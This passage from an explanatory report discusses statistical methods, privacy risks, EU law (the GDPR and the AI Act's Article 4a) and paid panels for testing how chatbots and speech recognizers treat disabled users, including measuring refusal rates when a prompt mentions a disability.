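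Paired prompts make better use of a sample because each prompt serves as its own comparison. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 questions with and without "I have epilepsy", and the model refuses ten of the plain versions and 20 of the others. If these came from two unrelated sets of questions, the difference would fall just short of significance, since chance would produce one that large about 7% of the time. But if the ten questions refused without the mention are also among the 20, then adding it changed ten answers to refusals and none the other way. If the mention made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and all ten would go the same way only about once in 500 tests. In this ideal case, about 780 pairs would be enough to tell a 2% refusal rate from a 1% rate. The advantage shrinks if the model's refusals vary from run to run.

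The same person can't record a sentence both with and without dysarthria. Testers can instead ask speakers with and without dysarthria to read the same sentences, which controls for wording but not for other differences between the speakers.

For groups that remain small, statisticians can borrow information from related groups. One simple method moves each group's measured rate toward the average:

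estimate = *M* + [*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (*Z* − *M*)

Here *Z* is the group's measured rate, *M* is the average across groups, *τ* is how much the groups' true rates typically differ from that average, and *σ* is the uncertainty in *Z* due to the group's sample size. Suppose the average refusal rate is 2% and true rates typically differ from it by one percentage point. If a model refuses two of a group's 20 prompts, the measured rate is 10%, but the estimate is 2.7%, because two refusals could easily be chance. If it refuses 200 of 2,000, the estimate is 9.3%.

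Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression is a more flexible version of the same idea. They were concerned about how quickly groups shrink when evaluators combine characteristics. In a sample of 5,000 patients with diabetes, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and only six were Hispanic women over 80. The method predicts each group's rate from its characteristics, such as age, sex and race, and from other relevant facts, such as earlier hospital visits. It also allows every combination an adjustment of its own. The computer chooses the coefficients, *θ*, that minimize this sum over all groups *a*:

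Σ (predicted rateₐ − measured rateₐ)² / *σ*ₐ² + *λ* × (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients *θ*)

The first part rewards predictions close to the measured rates and gives more weight to large groups, whose rates are more certain. The second part penalizes complicated explanations. The method returns each group's measured rate if *λ* is zero and gives every group the same average if *λ* is very large. The researchers chose a value in between by testing which one best predicted data they had held back.

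They drew their samples from a much larger set of hospital records, so they could compare the estimates with rates they already knew. Structured regression was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. Simpler methods, including the one in the formula above, produced estimates of similar quality, but they have no standard way to calculate intervals.

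Neither of the two datasets was about disability, and the method pulls estimates for extreme groups toward the middle. In the speech data, it lowered the estimated error rate for Black men, which was the highest, and raised the estimate for white women, which was the lowest. Error rates for people with severe dysarthria really are extreme, so if a test included only four of them, the method might make a recognizer look better than it is. A developer that uses such estimates should print the raw rate and the number of people next to them.

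Developers could also withhold results for groups below a minimum size, such as 20 people. The minimum has to count people rather than prompts, because otherwise one speaker with 1,000 recordings would meet it. This rule would keep the least reliable figures out of a report, but also leave out the people whose results are hidden by averages. Herlihy and colleagues observe that evaluators often drop small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", and may then overlook harm to them. Developers could still include these people in a list of known failures.

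### Rare combinations and the cost of disclosure

A minimum group size also protects privacy, because removing someone's name doesn't always make them anonymous. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, a town of 50,000 has about five people with it, and perhaps only one who is a woman in her thirties. A table of results by condition, town, sex and age could reveal to her neighbors what she asked a chatbot. Few developers would publish such a table, but they might store the records behind it, and a thief or a court could obtain them. Voice recordings are riskier, because friends may recognize an unusual voice.

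Readers can sometimes work out the figures in a hidden row from the figures that are published. Suppose a developer reports that 50 panel members use a switch, a braille display or a speech device, and gives results for 30 switch users and 18 people with speech devices, but leaves out the braille users. A reader can subtract to find that there were two braille users. If the report also gives the number of refusals for all 50 and for each published row, the reader can work out how often the model refused those two people. To prevent this, the developer would have to hide another figure as well.

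People have good reasons to care who knows about their disability. In the hiring experiment that Trewin cited, applicants who mentioned a disability got about a quarter fewer positive responses. The National Disability Rights Network's *Make It Count* (2026), a report on a meeting of advocates and researchers about the census, lists mistrust of the government, fear of discrimination and worry about how officials might use the data among the reasons disabled people don't take part in surveys. A chatbot company can offer less legal protection than a census bureau and has more commercial uses for the information. If it asked every user about disability, the people with the most to lose would be the least likely to answer, which would make the figures less accurate.

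### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health information, including disability, as a special category of personal data. Companies may process it only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Information counts as personal if someone could use it to identify a person, even indirectly, so a record without a name can be covered if it lists a rare condition, a town and an age.

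In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act to let more organizations process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Lawmakers described this work as a substantial public interest. The previous rule covered only developers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a also covers organizations that deploy those systems, and developers and deployers of other AI systems and models, which would include an ordinary chatbot. For the newly covered organizations, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The EU's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January to allow such processing only where strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text does so.

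The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article, which took effect on July 27. A developer that relies on it must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
- The developer restricts reuse of the data by technical means and protects it with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the developer documents their access.
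- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The developer's records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

The first condition would probably rule out sensitive data for many refusal tests, because paired prompts can show how a model reacts to the word "epilepsy" without involving anyone who has it. The condition would be easier to meet for dysarthric speech or blind people's photographs, which are hard to imitate. The fourth condition seems to prevent a developer from handing the recordings to an outside auditor under this article, although outside checks are the best remedy for figures that flatter the developer. The fifth makes it harder to rerun the same test on next year's model. None of the six prevents a developer from publishing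 group results that don't identify anyone.

Companies must still coordinate such tests with their GDPR duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July summary by the law firm DLA Piper. Those duties could change, because a separate proposal on data and privacy was still going through the legislative process at that time. The Council of the EU describes its changes to the GDPR as clarifications that preserve the same level of protection.

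### CDT's reply

Aboulafia and colleagues accept that disability data is sensitive, but they think the lack of it also harms disabled people. Without it, an auditor can't tell whether a few complaints are part of a pattern or whether a fix has worked. They recommend collecting disability data, with people's knowledge and consent, wherever organizations already collect data on age, race, ethnicity and gender, and they explicitly reject mass surveillance. Organizations should collect only what a project needs, use it only for the purpose people agreed to, and delete it routinely and on request. The forms must also work with screen readers, because an inaccessible survey would exclude some disabled people.

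These safeguards answer the objection that collecting disability data must be intrusive, but only if the company keeps its promises. Under this recommendation, a company whose chatbot doesn't ask users about their race or gender would have no reason to ask about disability. The recommendation applies more naturally to research studies and hiring systems, where organizations often collect demographic data already.

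Aboulafia and colleagues add that incomplete data may be better than none, which is reasonable if the developer explains what is missing. A figure based on 40 blind volunteers can reveal a serious fault in how a model reads medicine labels, even if it can't show how often the fault affects blind people in general.

### A paid panel

A developer can avoid recording disability in ordinary use by paying a panel of people who agree to take part in testing. Members would answer questions once, for this purpose, about their disability and how they use technology, and then bring requests to the product being tested. The developer would not need to ask its other users about disability or guess it from their behavior. Because members could give explicit consent, the developer would not have to rely on Article 4a. It could also ask their permission to share recordings with an auditor or keep them for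 later models. Members would have to be free to refuse or withdraw consent.

Suppose 200 people with atypical speech gave ten voice commands each, and the correlation between results from the same person was 0.2. Their 2,000 commands would provide about as much information as 714 independent ones. With a comparison panel of the same size, that would be just enough to distinguish a 15% error rate from a 10% one. To distinguish refusal rates of 2% and 1%, the developer would need about 650 people in each panel. At $50 a session, two panels of 200 would cost $20,000 in payments, plus the larger expense of finding people and helping them take part. Separate panels of 200 for nine types of disability would require 1,800 disabled people, so a developer would still have to choose which types to cover.

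A panel can include people whom usage data misses, such as those who gave up on a voice assistant after a week, but panels miss people too. Hall and colleagues' sample was more educated and more female than the disabled population. It left out everyone over 64 and probably many people without reliable internet access or with severe intellectual disabilities. Aboulafia and colleagues point out that researchers also tend to leave out people in group homes and prisons. A developer could give more weight to underrepresented groups, but weighting can't correct for groups that are missing from the panel entirely.

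People also behave differently when they know that someone is watching. They may speak more carefully, or choose a time of day when their medication is working. The blind man with the painkillers might take a second photograph for a researcher, though at home, in pain, he would have sent the first. Many people would dictate a shopping list for a study but would not ask about suicidal thoughts or a violent partner. For sensitive requests like these, a developer would still depend on written prompts, or on users who donate a conversation afterward.
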